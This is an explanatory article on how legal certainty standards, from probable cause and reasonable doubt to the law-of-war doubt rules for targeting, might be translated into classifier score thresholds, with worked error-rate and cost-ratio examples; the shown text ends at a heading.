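# Turning legal standards of certainty into classifier decision thresholds

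## What certainty standards and classifier thresholds are

A certainty standard is a legal rule for how sure people must be before they convict a defendant, search a car, delete a post or attack a target. Lawmakers and judges express these standards in words, such as "beyond reasonable doubt" or "probable cause". A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes. It usually gives each case a numerical score, and its operator picks a threshold, or cutoff, at or above which cases are flagged or acted on. Police forces, online platforms and armies use classifiers for decisions that certainty standards govern, which raises the question of whether anyone can translate a standard into a threshold.

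An army might use a decision-support system, which is software that proposes or ranks options while a person makes the final decision. Suppose that the system analyzes phone and movement records and gives one man a score of 87 out of 100 for membership of an enemy armed group. The officer who reads the score must obey Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that is part of the law of war, also called international humanitarian law. Under that article, anyone whose status is in doubt "shall be considered to be a civilian". The man appears on the list of proposed targets if the threshold is 80, but not if it is 90. The treaty doesn't specify a threshold, and a score of 87 may not mean that 87 out of 100 men with that score are fighters.

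### The standards

The best-known certainty standards are standards of proof, which courts apply to disputed facts. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court explained that a standard of proof sets the confidence that society expects a judge or jury to have in their conclusions and divides the risk of error between the two sides. Other standards bind people outside the courtroom, including police officers, military commanders and, under the United Kingdom's *Online Safety Act 2023*, the companies that run online platforms.

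| Certainty standard | What it requires | Legal source | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | An objective basis for suspecting this particular person | Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution | Brief police stops |
| Probable cause | A "fair probability" of finding contraband or evidence of a crime | Fourth Amendment | Police searches |
| Balance of probabilities (in the US, preponderance of the evidence) | The fact is more likely than not | Common law | Most civil cases |
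| Clear and convincing evidence | More than a preponderance, less than proof beyond reasonable doubt | US due process and state law | Involuntary commitment to a mental hospital, deportation, some fraud claims |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | Proof that excludes a wrongful conviction as nearly as possible | Common law; in the US also the Due Process Clause | Criminal convictions |
| Reasonable grounds to infer | Grounds to infer every element of an offence, and no grounds to infer a successful defence | *Online Safety Act 2023*, section 192 | Platforms' judgements about illegal content |
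| Doubt rule for persons | In doubt, treat the person as a civilian | Additional Protocol I, Article 50(1) | Choosing targets |
| Doubt rule for objects | In doubt, presume that a normally civilian object is not serving military action | Additional Protocol I, Article 52(3) | Choosing targets |
| Reasonable commander | A reasonable commander, with the information then available, could have decided the same way | Commentary and case law on attacks that harm civilians | Reviewing attacks |

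American courts choose a standard of proof by deciding how the two sides should share the risk of error. In an ordinary dispute over money, they share it about equally, so a preponderance of the evidence is enough. In a criminal trial, society takes on almost all of the risk, so the state must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. In *Addington*, the Supreme Court chose a standard between these two. Frank Addington's mother had asked a Texas court to commit him to a state mental hospital indefinitely. The justices thought the loss of liberty too serious for him to share the risk of error equally with the state. They also feared that psychiatrists, whose diagnoses are uncertain, might never be able to prove illness and dangerousness beyond a reasonable doubt, and that patients who needed treatment would go without it. So they required clear and convincing evidence.

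British courts do not use the middle level. The common law recognises only two standards of proof, civil and criminal, according to a ruling summarised in the Law Gazette. In the 2008 child-protection case *In re B (Children)*, the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, held that a grave accusation does not raise the civil standard. The UK Supreme Court chose between the same two standards in *R (Maughan) v Her Majesty's Senior Coroner for Oxfordshire* (2020), when it set the standard for a coroner's conclusion of suicide.

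The standards for police stops and searches are lower than those for trials. Reasonable suspicion requires more than a hunch but considerably less than a preponderance. In *Kansas v. Glover* (2020), a deputy sheriff stopped a pickup truck after checking its number plate and learning that the owner's driving licence was revoked. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted his assumption that the owner was driving as common sense, and added that reasonable suspicion "falls considerably short" of 51% accuracy. That is about as close as these cases come to giving a number, and it is only an upper limit. Probable cause requires more than reasonable suspicion, but in *Florida v. Harris* (2013) the Court repeated that preponderance and reasonable doubt have no place in the decision to search, and that probable cause is not capable of "precise definition or quantification".

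Additional Protocol I binds 174 states. The United States is not one of them, as Michael Schmitt, a law-of-war scholar at West Point, notes in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023). However, the US Department of Defense added its own presumption to its *Law of War Manual* in 2023. Commanders must presume that a person or object is protected unless the available information indicates a military objective. The treaty's rule on objects is narrower than its rule on persons, covering only objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as places of worship, houses and schools. Lawyers dispute how much doubt bars an attack under either rule. Under one expert manual on air and missile warfare, which Schmitt quotes, an attack is barred when there is enough doubt to make a reasonable attacker in similar circumstances hold back.

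The reasonable-commander test was developed for a different problem, weighing civilian harm against military advantage. Even when a target is plainly military, the law forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. A committee that advised the prosecutor of the ICTY (the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia) on NATO's 1999 bombing campaign noted that these are unlike things, and that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would probably weigh them differently. It proposed weighing them as a "reasonable military commander" would, and expected disagreement in close cases and agreement in many clear ones. The test was therefore meant to judge how a commander weighs harm against advantage, and applies only by extension to whether the commander identified the target correctly.

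### Judging a fact and judging a person

A standard of proof resembles a classifier threshold in that it turns uncertain evidence into a yes or a no. A court applying the standard finds either that something happened or that it did not. Lord Hoffmann described this in *In re B (Children)* as "a binary system in which the only values are 0 and 1". If the judge is left unsure, the party with the burden of proving the fact loses.

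Reasonable suspicion and probable cause instead test whether an officer had good enough grounds at the time, so an officer can pass the test and still turn out to be wrong. *Florida v. Harris* concerned Aldo, a police dog trained to smell five kinds of drug. Aldo signalled at Clayton Harris's truck, and his handler searched it and found none of the five, but did find ingredients for making methamphetamine. Aldo later signalled at the same truck again, and this time the handler found nothing of interest. The U.S. Supreme Court looked at how Aldo had performed in training, where the testers knew which vehicles and buildings held drugs, and refused to judge the grounds for a search by what the search turned up.

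Section 192 of the British act also tests conduct. A platform must judge content on the information reasonably available to it, and what counts as available depends on its size and capacity and on whether people, automated systems or both make the judgement. But the legal effect is stronger than that of probable cause. Probable cause only permits an officer to search, whereas a platform with reasonable grounds to infer that a post is illegal must treat it as illegal.

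In the law of war, both kinds of standard can apply to the same shot. *Case No. IT-98-29-T*, the ICTY's 2003 trial judgment on General Stanislav Galić over the shelling and sniping of Sarajevo, treats Article 50(1) as a rule about reasonable belief. A soldier must not attack a person when it is not reasonable, in the circumstances and on the information available, to believe that the person is a combatant. Clothing, activity, age and sex may bear on the question. But when the soldier is tried for the attack, the prosecution has to show that a reasonable person could not have believed the victim was a combatant. The tribunal's appeal judges made the same distinction for objects in the case of Dario Kordić and Mario Čerkez, in a passage reproduced by the Case Matrix Network, an online service on international criminal law. They held that the words "in case of doubt" govern how a soldier should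 behave, and that the prosecution must prove an object was civilian when the soldier's guilt is at issue.

Doubt therefore protects the potential target during an attack but protects the attacker at trial. An acquittal does not establish that the attacker obeyed the doubt rule. An army that set its threshold based on which attacks would lead to convictions would set it too low.

The distinction also matters when interpreting a classifier's test results, which show how many of the people the program flagged really were fighters. An officer who acts on a mistaken flag can still meet a conduct standard if there was good reason to trust the flag, and a correct flag does not excuse an officer who had no such reason.

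### Scores, thresholds and errors

Many classifiers sort cases into two classes by computing a score for each case and then comparing it with a threshold (Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini, 2018, *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences*). People may informally treat the score as a probability, but it need not be one. A learning algorithm usually builds the scoring rule from examples with known answers, but someone has to choose the threshold separately before the system goes into use.

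Suppose that the army's system has scored 1,000 people, and that a careful investigation later establishes that 100 of them were fighters and 900 were civilians. The base rate, which is the share of the target class among everyone screened, is 10%. Any threshold then splits the 1,000 into four groups. A flagged fighter is a true positive and a flagged civilian is a false positive. A fighter whom the system fails to flag is a false negative, and a civilian whom it leaves alone is a true negative. With made-up but plausible numbers, three possible thresholds compare like this:

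| Threshold | Fighters flagged (true positives) | Fighters missed (false negatives) | Civilians flagged (false positives) | Civilians left alone (true negatives) | False positive rate | Miss rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 95 | 5 | 90 | 810 | 10% | 5% | 51% |
| 80 | 80 | 20 | 27 | 873 | 3% | 20% | 75% |
| 95 | 50 | 50 | 9 | 891 | 1% | 50% | 85% |

The last three columns divide by different totals. The false positive rate is the share of people outside the target class whom the system flags, which at a threshold of 80 is 27 civilians out of 900. The miss rate is the share of the target class that the system fails to flag, here 20 fighters out of 100. Precision is the share of flagged people who belong to the target class, here 80 fighters out of 107.

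Confusing these numbers can lead to serious mistakes. The system wrongly flags only 3% of civilians, but a quarter of the people it flags are civilians, because there are nine times as many civilians as fighters. Precision would fall further if fighters were rarer. An officer who hears only the 3% figure might wrongly conclude that each flagged person is 97% certain to be a fighter. Overall accuracy, the share of all cases that the system sorts correctly, is even less helpful. It is 95.3% at a threshold of 80, but a program that never flagged anybody would score 90% on the same population.

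Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. If the army raises it from 60 to 95, the system flags 81 fewer civilians but misses 45 more fighters. To reduce both errors, the army needs a better scoring method. Engineers therefore often compare scoring methods across all possible thresholds, using a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the share of the target class that the system catches against the false positive rate.

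The choice of point on the curve depends on how bad each error is. Scantamburlo and colleagues give the examples of email filtering, where deleting a valid message may be worse than letting an unwanted one through, and a home pregnancy test, where the worse error depends on who is using the test and why. The cost ratio is how much worse people judge a wrongful action to be than a wrongful failure to act.

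In a calibrated system, about 90 in 100 cases scored 0.9 belong to the target class, so the man's score of 87 would mean about an 87% chance that he is a fighter. The table allows a rough check of the system's calibration. Raising the threshold from 80 to 95 removes 30 fighters and 18 civilians from the flagged group, so about 63 in 100 people with scores from 80 up to 95 are fighters. The system is therefore overconfident in this range, and the man's chance of being a fighter is closer to three in five. The 75% precision at a threshold of 80 also overstates this chance, because it averages people in his range with the 59 people who scored 95 or more.

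These figures describe the people in the test. They apply to new people only if the new people come from a similar population, which is a strong assumption. Scantamburlo and colleagues note that a pregnancy test tried only on teenagers might not perform as well on middle-aged women. The same could happen when an army moves its system from one town to another.

### Four positions on the threshold

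There are four positions on what a certainty standard implies for the officer's threshold. The first is that the seriousness of each kind of error determines a single cutoff, which rises as a wrongful attack becomes worse relative to a wrongful failure to attack. The second is that the cutoff must change with circumstances such as urgency or the target's value. The third is that no number can express a legal standard. The fourth is that the standard applies to the whole method by which an organisation builds, tests and uses the system, rather than to an individual score.

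## The case for deriving a threshold from the costs of error

Under the first position, lawmakers can calculate a threshold once they have decided how bad each kind of mistake is. The philosopher Lewis Ross, in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof*, compares lawmakers to a fisherman choosing how fine a net to use. The best net depends on what the fish he wants are worth and what the unwanted ones cost him.

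### The formula

Suppose that p is the probability that a person belongs to the target class. A is the cost of acting against someone who does not belong to it, and B is the cost of leaving alone someone who does. Acting is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × A. Holding back is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × B. Acting is therefore the better choice when

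(1 − p) × A < p × B.

Adding p × A to both sides gives A < p × (A + B), and dividing by A + B gives

p > A / (A + B).

The right-hand side is the threshold, p*. It depends only on the cost ratio, A divided by B, because doubling both costs leaves the fraction unchanged. In *Burden of Proof*, Louis Kaplow (2012) uses this point against the common argument that criminal trials need a high standard because so much is at stake. High stakes also make a wrongful acquittal more serious, and the threshold stays the same if both costs rise in the same proportion.

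If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.50, which matches the balance of probabilities. For criminal trials, the usual starting point is the 18th-century English jurist William Blackstone's remark that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If this means a wrongful conviction costs ten times as much as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91. For example, if 100 defendants each have a 90% chance of being guilty, convicting them all would punish about ten innocent people, at a cost of 10 × 10 = 100. Acquitting them all would free about 90 guilty people, at a cost of 90, so acquittal is slightly better. At 92%, convicting costs 80 and acquitting costs 92, so conviction is better.

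The legal scholar Hylke Jellema (2025), in *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory*, cites two other ratios. Voltaire would acquit two guilty people to save one innocent person, and Benjamin Franklin would acquit a hundred.

| Cost of wrongful action compared with wrongful inaction | Threshold | Associated with |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0.50 | Ordinary civil cases |
| 2 to 1 | 0.67 | Voltaire |
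| 10 to 1 | 0.91 | Blackstone |
| 100 to 1 | 0.99 | Franklin |

The calculation also works in reverse, because a threshold of p* implies a cost ratio of p* / (1 − p*). If the score of 87 were a true probability, attacking the man would make sense only if killing a civilian were less than 6.7 times as bad as leaving a fighter alone. If his real chance of being a fighter is nearer 63%, the limit falls to about 1.7 times. An army that sets a threshold on a probability acts as though it had chosen such a ratio, even if it has never discussed one.

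The best argument for the first position is probably that a legislature that names no number leaves the trade-off to whoever decides each case. Pi, Parisi and Luppi (2020) cite studies of mock juries and surveys of judges in which people understood "reasonable doubt" in very different ways. They conclude that courts convict some defendants and acquit others on nearly identical facts, only because the people judging them read the phrase differently.

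### How the idea spread

The American law professor John Kaplan published the formula in the *Stanford Law Review* in 1968, and Alan Cullison independently reached a similar analysis. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare give Kaplan's version, which is the same rule in different notation, as P > 1 / (1 + Dg/Di), where Dg is the harm of acquitting a guilty person and Di is the harm of convicting an innocent one.

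In *In re Winship* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Constitution requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt in criminal cases. Justice John Marshall Harlan cited Kaplan in a separate opinion, writing that the choice of standard should "reflect an assessment of the comparative social disutility" of the two errors. According to *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (DeKay, 1996), later decisions kept Harlan's emphasis on weighing the errors, but the Court has never endorsed a particular ratio. The closest it came was in 1978, when it called a ten-to-one ratio "perhaps not an unreasonable assumption".

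Harlan weighed how bad the errors are, not how often each occurs. DeKay showed that a 91% threshold need not produce ten wrongful acquittals for each wrongful conviction. The threshold also doesn't mean that 9% of convictions are wrong, since most convicted defendants will have a probability of guilt well above it.

Doctors use the same reasoning when deciding whether to treat a patient who may not be ill. DeKay cites medical papers from 1975 and 1980 that set a treatment threshold by comparing the harm of treating healthy patients with the benefit of treating sick ones. In *Fairness in machine learning*, Robert Long (2020) applies similar reasoning to COMPAS, a program that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to be rearrested. Some American judges use these scores when deciding on bail. Long argues that any procedure based on predictions exposes people to the risk of a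 wrong decision, and that a fair procedure gives their interests proper weight by setting the right threshold.

### Putting a value on correct decisions

Kaplan's formula counts only the two mistakes. But a trial can also end correctly, and people may not value a correct conviction and a correct acquittal equally. If U stands for the value of an outcome, the fuller formula is

p* = [U(innocent acquitted) − U(innocent convicted)] / {[U(innocent acquitted) − U(innocent convicted)] + [U(guilty convicted) − U(guilty acquitted)]}.

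Jellema takes an example from the law professor Erik Lillquist, who gave a value of 0 to acquitting an innocent person, 1 to convicting a guilty person, −1 to acquitting a guilty person and −10 to convicting an innocent person. The threshold is then 10 / (10 + 2), or 83%. Wrongful conviction is still ten times as bad as wrongful acquittal, but the threshold is eight points lower than Kaplan's. Other reasonable values that keep the ten-to-one ratio give thresholds from 55% to 95%.

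The ratio is a poor guide because the zero point of these values is arbitrary, as it is on the Celsius scale, where 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. Subtracting 10 from each of Lillquist's values changes no preference and leaves the threshold at 83%. But it moves wrongful acquittal from −1 to −11 and wrongful conviction from −10 to −20, so the ratio falls from 10 to less than 2.

The remedy is to compare each mistake with the correct decision about the same person. In Lillquist's example, convicting an innocent person is 10 points worse than acquitting that person, and acquitting a guilty person is 2 points worse than convicting them. The ratio is therefore 5 to 1, and the simple formula gives 5/6, the same 83%. A and B have to be these differences. An army would ask how much worse it is to kill a civilian than to leave that civilian alone, and how much worse to leave a fighter alone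 than to attack him.

### Deterrence and the chilling of lawful conduct

So far the formula has taken the facts about a defendant as fixed, much as a doctor does with a patient, and dealt only with how to respond to them. Kaplow, a law professor at Harvard, thinks this leaves out a main purpose of courts, which is to influence what people do before anyone goes to trial. The prospect of punishment deters harmful acts, but because courts make mistakes, it also discourages lawful ones, an effect lawyers call chilling. A company may avoid offering a low promotional price because it could look like an illegal attempt to drive out competitors, and a doctor may turn away high-risk patients for fear of being sued.

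In *On the Optimal Burden of Proof*, also from 2012, Kaplow models this with two groups of people. One group can commit a harmful act and the other a harmless act that looks similar. The government examines some of these acts and obtains evidence about each, represented as a single number that tends to be higher for harmful acts. It punishes everyone whose number passes a cutoff, which is almost exactly how a classifier works. The best cutoff in the model is the one at which the benefit of deterring more harmful acts by lowering it slightly equals the loss from chilling more harmless ones.

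The cutoff in this model applies to the strength of the evidence, not to the probability of guilt. Kaplow separates them because the probability of guilt depends on who ends up in court, which depends on the cutoff itself. A lawmaker who considers only how sure the court should be would miss this effect. Raising the cutoff makes both harmful acts and harmless acts that look suspicious less risky, so more people do them. Because there are then more acts to examine, the higher cutoff can increase the number of people punished for harmless acts. It can even lower the probability of guilt needed for punishment.

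Kaplow (2024) expresses the strength of evidence as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. A likelihood ratio test accepts the claim when this ratio exceeds a critical value. Classifier developers can estimate such ratios by comparing the scores of people known to belong to the target class with those of people known not to. But to choose the critical value in Kaplow's way, they would also need to know how many people the system would deter from harmful acts and how many it would discourage from lawful ones.

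Henrik Lando (2003), in *Prevention of Crime and the Optimal Standard of Proof in Criminal Law*, tried to estimate the costs of error for one crime, sexual violence against women in Denmark. Lando surveyed 49 graduate students and staff at Copenhagen Business School. The median respondent would accept ten wrongful acquittals, or five more assaults, to avoid one wrongful conviction. Lando therefore set the cost of a wrongful acquittal at 1, a wrongful conviction at 10 and an assault at 2. Imprisoning someone added a cost of about 0.17.

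If punishment prevents no crime, these figures give the familiar result. Convicting an innocent person costs 10.17 and convicting a guilty person gains 0.83, so the threshold is 10.17 / (10.17 + 0.83), or 92%. Prevention adds a term to the denominator for the assaults that more convictions would deter. Lando estimated this term at 4.2, which lowers the threshold to 67%. Lando illustrates this with a court that lowers its standard from 75% to 65% and convicts ten more people, of whom about seven are guilty and three innocent. In terms of justice alone, the change does about 25 points more harm than good. But Lando estimated that the extra convictions would also prevent about nine assaults, worth 27 points, so the change is barely worth making.

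The threshold depends heavily on how strongly punishment deters crime. Lando assumed that a 10% increase in expected punishment reduces crime by about 1%, and noted a higher published estimate of 1.5%. The higher estimate lowers the threshold to about 59%. A rough calculation for the United States gave 82%.

Lando also assumed that wrongful convictions don't weaken deterrence, because if Smith decides not to steal Jones's car, there is usually no theft for which a court could wrongly convict him. However, Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, report that standard economic theory predicts that convicting an innocent person weakens deterrence as much as acquitting a guilty one, because people gain less from obeying the law if courts may punish them anyway. Lando accepts this for offences such as speeding, where a driver who keeps to the limit can still receive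 a fine. The same would apply to a platform that removed many lawful posts by mistake, since users would have less reason to follow its rules.

### When the fact lies in the future

Courts sometimes detain people for what they might do. Jellema thinks the cost formula suits these preventive measures better than ordinary trials. Claims about the future are a matter of probability, and the measures are meant to prevent harm, which already involves weighing costs against benefits. Punishing a past crime also raises questions of guilt and desert, which are harder to compare with those costs and benefits.

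To test the formula, Jellema imagines a law that allows courts to confine repeat violent offenders in a treatment institution for up to two years if they are "likely" to seriously harm others. Leaving a harmless person free has a value of 0, and leaving a dangerous person free has the worst value, −1. Jellema first assumes values of −0.1 for confining a harmless person and −0.05 for confining a dangerous one. The fuller formula then gives a threshold of about 10%.

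Jellema rejects this threshold as far too low, because courts could then confine people on slight evidence. The assumption behind the threshold came from the psychologist John Monahan, who suggested in 1977 that it might be better for ten harmless people to spend three days in hospital than for one dangerous person to go free and kill someone. Two years of confinement is much worse than three days, and most violence is not murder. Jellema therefore changes the value of confining a harmless person to −0.7 and of confining a dangerous one to −0.35. These values raise the threshold to about 52%, close to an ordinary reading of "likely".

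The right threshold could still vary greatly from case to case. Using the simpler formula, Jellema gets 9% for a short confinement that might prevent a killing and 91% for a long one that might prevent a minor assault. Judges also differ widely. In a 2003 study that Jellema cites, they set thresholds from 1% to 56% for short-term commitment to a psychiatric hospital.

Some American laws apply two standards at once, requiring proof beyond a reasonable doubt that a person is "likely" to cause harm. Under one interpretation, from the law professor Fredrick Vars, the court must be at least 90% confident that the true risk is above 50%. Vars calculated that, for one risk-assessment tool, this would require a predicted risk of at least 65%. Christopher Slobogin, also a law professor, calls the double standard a "sleight of hand" because it sounds demanding but applies the strict standard only to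 confidence in the prediction. For a classifier, the two standards would be separate settings, one for how high a person's risk must be and one for how reliable the estimate must be.

### Disagreement over the values

The formula gives a sound threshold only if the costs put into it are sound, and people disagree a great deal about those costs. In *Re-thinking the criminal standard of proof* (2009), Larry Laudan and Harry Saunders found that even legal scholars do not agree on the values of the four trial outcomes. They also found no theoretical basis for the common belief that every plausible set of values leads to a very high standard of proof.

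The widest gap Jellema reports comes from a 2011 study of physical restraints in psychiatric hospitals. Former patients thought that one unnecessary use of restraints was as bad as 141 failures to use them when needed. Doctors thought that one such failure was as bad as seven unnecessary uses. Under the simple formula, the typical patient would want staff to be more than 99% sure before using restraints, while the typical doctor would accept 12.5%. Averaging these answers would produce a threshold that neither group accepts. Some people reject the whole exercise of weighing one error against another. In Lando's survey, 15 of the 49 respondents answered the question about wrongful acquittals with zero or an infinite number.

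One reply is to ask better questions. Laudan and Saunders suggest asking judges and jurors how much they would pay to turn a wrongful acquittal into a correct conviction, and how much to turn a wrongful conviction into a correct acquittal. These amounts correspond to the two differences in the formula. People may also revise their values when they see the consequences. Jellema describes a 1981 study in which some respondents did so after learning that their values implied a surprisingly low standard for criminal conviction.

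Jellema's reply is to use reflective equilibrium, a philosophical method of adjusting general principles and judgements about cases until the two agree. This is how the treatment-institution threshold moved from 10% to 52%. The method makes the assumptions explicit, so critics can challenge them one by one. But it weakens the claim that costs determine the threshold. Jellema had good reasons for changing the values, but looked for them because 10% seemed wrong, and someone who found 10% acceptable would have kept the original values.

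A more technical objection is that the cost of a mistake may depend on the probability of guilt. Convicting an innocent person who seemed 60% likely to be guilty may be worse than convicting one whose guilt seemed certain. In that case the formula might produce several thresholds, or none. DeKay replies that if the cost of convicting an innocent person falls linearly as the probability of guilt rises, and the cost of acquitting a guilty person rises linearly, the net benefit of convicting follows a parabola. Because this parabola is negative when guilt is impossible and positive when guilt is certain, it crosses zero only once in between, so there is still exactly one threshold.

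The costs also differ between crimes, so applying the formula strictly would set different standards of proof for shoplifting and murder. Ross's *Criminal proof* rejects cost-based arguments for such a flexible standard, but defends a higher standard for crimes with heavier punishments on other grounds.

### Whether anyone can do the calculation

Even people who agreed on all the values might be unable to use the formula. It gives a threshold for the probability of guilt, but jurors see only how guilty a defendant looks after hearing the evidence. To turn that impression into a probability, they would need to know how often trials make innocent people look guilty and guilty people look innocent. Nobody knows this, because nobody has an independent list of which defendants are guilty. Jurors see only one case, and legislators can count verdicts but can't tell which are correct. Restaging a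 trial before many mock juries would show how often juries agree, but they could all be wrong.

Attempts to estimate the errors show how serious the gap is. In *When the 'Not-Guilty' Falsely Pass for Innocent*, Laudan (2015) first assumed that roughly 7,500 people, about half of those acquitted at trial, are guilty, and suspected that the true number was higher. *Laudan's Error* objects that he gives no adequate argument for the number of wrongful acquittals, or for blaming them on any particular standard of proof.

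Supporters of the formula can reply that jurors don't need these statistics, because in DeKay's version of decision theory the decision-makers estimate the probabilities themselves. A juror who is 80% sure of guilt and thinks a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal should acquit, even if no one has measured how accurate trials are. This makes the rule usable, but the rule no longer guarantees good results. If jurors who feel 95% sure are right only 80% of the time, they will convict many people whom the formula would acquit if it used the correct probability.

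Classifiers have an advantage over juries if their developers can test them on cases with known answers, because the developers can then check the scores' calibration, correct them if necessary, and apply the formula. But reliable answers are often missing in the settings where certainty standards matter most. COMPAS is meant to predict reoffending, but as Long points out, its developers can check it only against rearrests, which also depend on whom the police choose to arrest. In preventive detention, nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released. An army may never learn whether the people it killed were fighters.

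## The case for a threshold that moves with the circumstances: doubt in the law of war

The second position is that the consequences of error vary too much from one decision to the next for any single threshold to suit them all. Most of its support comes from lawyers who write about military attacks. A commander may have a week to watch a house or a few seconds to decide whether a man is carrying a rifle, and the person in view may be an enemy leader or a cook.

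### What the treaty leaves open

The doubt rules in Articles 50(1) and 52(3) of Additional Protocol I do not specify how much doubt counts. Read literally, they would bar an attack whenever the attacker had any doubt. In *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (2019), Michael Schmitt and Michael Schauss, a US Army lawyer, reject that reading and argue that states have always attacked some targets despite some doubt.

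The delegates who drafted the treaty between 1974 and 1977 discussed the problem without settling it. Some wanted a sharper rule that soldiers would find easier to understand. Australia proposed that attackers presume a person to be a civilian until his status was "otherwise established". Belgium and the United Kingdom proposed that the presumption last until there were reasonable grounds to suppose that the person was about to commit a hostile act, which would have made behaviour the test. The delegates rejected both amendments. Their only change was to replace "presumed" with "considered", so that the article would not clash with a rule about prisoners of war.

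The presumption for objects came from Sweden, whose delegation thought doubt about buildings inevitable. Some delegates wanted an exception for "contact zones", where troops might have to fire first for their own safety, and warned that soldiers would not respect a rule that put them at risk. The final text has no such exception. In its 1987 commentary, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which had prepared the first draft of the treaty, wrote that even in contact areas attackers must be "certain" that a civilian building holds enemy fighters or military objects. Geoffrey Corn, a law professor and former US Army lawyer, objects that this passage gives no indication of how much information makes an attacker certain. He tries to fill that gap in *Targeting, Command Judgment, and a Proposed Quantum of Information Component* (2012).

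Lawyers agree on a minimum. Three participants in the drafting conference, Michael Bothe, Karl Josef Partsch and Waldemar Solf, wrote in their own commentary that attackers must act honestly on the information they have, and not on "mere speculation". The US Department of Defense accepts this too. Lawyers disagree about how much more than speculation an attacker needs.

### The words that states and courts use

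When the United Kingdom ratified the treaty in 1998, it declared that a person gets the benefit of the doubt only in cases of "substantial doubt", after the commander has assessed information from all sources. It added that the rule does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops or preserve the military situation. As Schmitt and Schauss point out, this makes the amount of doubt that bars an attack depend partly on military factors. A man whose status was uncertain might be protected from attack on a distant hillside but not while walking towards a British patrol. France made a similar reservation.

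In *Galić*, the ICTY applied a test of reasonable belief. American forces in Afghanistan and Iraq needed "positive identification" before firing, which their rules of engagement (the orders that tell troops when they may use force) defined as "reasonable certainty" that the target was a legitimate military target. In 2013 the White House set a stricter standard for counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields, requiring "near certainty" both about the target and that the strike would not injure or kill non-combatants.

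These phrases can't simply be ranked from lenient to strict, because they have different purposes. The British declaration interprets the treaty, while "near certainty" was a policy stricter than the law required. Schmitt and Schauss complain that the word "positive" misleads soldiers into thinking the law sets a single level of certainty.

The ICRC has avoided fixing a threshold of certainty. Its 2009 guidance on civilians who take part in fighting says the standard must reflect the certainty that an attacker can reasonably achieve in the circumstances, given factors including the available intelligence, the urgency of the situation, and the harm that a mistaken decision would do to the attacker's own forces or to protected people and objects. The same passage, as quoted by Loren Voss, an intelligence officer in the US Air Force Reserve, denies that the standard is comparable to the strict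 one in criminal trials. Voss's *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* (2025) treats the required level as a matter of reasonableness. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* on cyber operations accepts the presumption of civilian status for persons as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty, but calls the amount of doubt that triggers it "unsettled".

There are practical reasons not to fix the level of certainty an attack requires. Corn's example is "templated" fire, in which artillery shells a place where the enemy probably is but hasn't been seen, such as a likely gun position or a narrow pass on its expected route. The commander relies on intelligence, experience and knowledge of how the enemy usually fights. Corn argues that requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt would make these tactics impossible. In *Handling Uncertainty in the Law of Attack*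 (Articles of War, 2023), Schmitt calls a single point on a scale of certainty an oversimplification, because forces in the field weigh what they would gain from the attack against the danger of being wrong.

### The change to the American manual

When the US Department of Defense first issued its *Law of War Manual* in 2015, it denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. According to *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023), the department reasoned that a presumption might demand more certainty than war allows and would probably increase the risk of harm to civilians, presumably because fighters could exploit it by blending in with civilians. In 2016 Schmitt and two other law professors, Oona Hathaway and Marty Lederman, called the department's legal claim "clearly mistaken".

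The department reversed its position on 31 July 2023. The presumption is now the "starting point" for a commander's judgement. Commanders may attack despite some doubt if they decide in good faith on the information available, take feasible precautions to verify the target and meet their other duties to reduce harm to civilians. What is reasonable may depend on the time and resources available, the risks to civilians from a mistake, the risks to friendly forces and the expected military advantage. The department therefore combined the presumption with a movable threshold. Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* reports that the revision also added a subsection on precautions to verify targets.

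*DoD's law of war about-face* defends the department's original reasoning. In *The Civilian Presumption Misnomer* (Articles of War, 2023), Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts object to the word "presumption." A former combat soldier who became a military lawyer objects in *Practical Concerns Related to the Presumption of Civilian Status* (Articles of War) that the department gave no precise standard for overcoming the presumption. In *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War* (2023), Voss finds the change to the department's legal interpretation significant but the guidance on applying it confusing. Schmitt welcomes the revision but accepts that the word "presumption" might make American forces too cautious, and hopes that training will prevent this.

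The critics are right that the revision does not set a threshold. It bars a commander with no information from attacking. When there is information, it has to "indicate" a military objective, and a lawyer could read that word as anything from slightly more likely than not to nearly certain. The practical change may also have been small, because the US Army and Marine Corps had already told their troops in a 2019 handbook to treat doubtful persons and objects as civilian, though as policy, not law.

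The 2023 wording still appears to be in force, since none of the newest articles collected in Just Security's *Law of War Manual*, as of late November 2026, announces another edition. But the department has since cut back the staff who help commanders apply it. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replaced the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force and abolished "civilian environment teams", which had worked to limit harm to civilians during operations. *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reports that the military has killed hundreds of noncombatants since Hegseth gutted its civilian-harm programme, and that the programme may be partly restored because of the backlash. Their figures do not show how many of those deaths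 the programme would have prevented. Where the standard depends on the information available, cutting the people who gather information about civilians can weaken protection without any change to the manual.

### Corn's tiers

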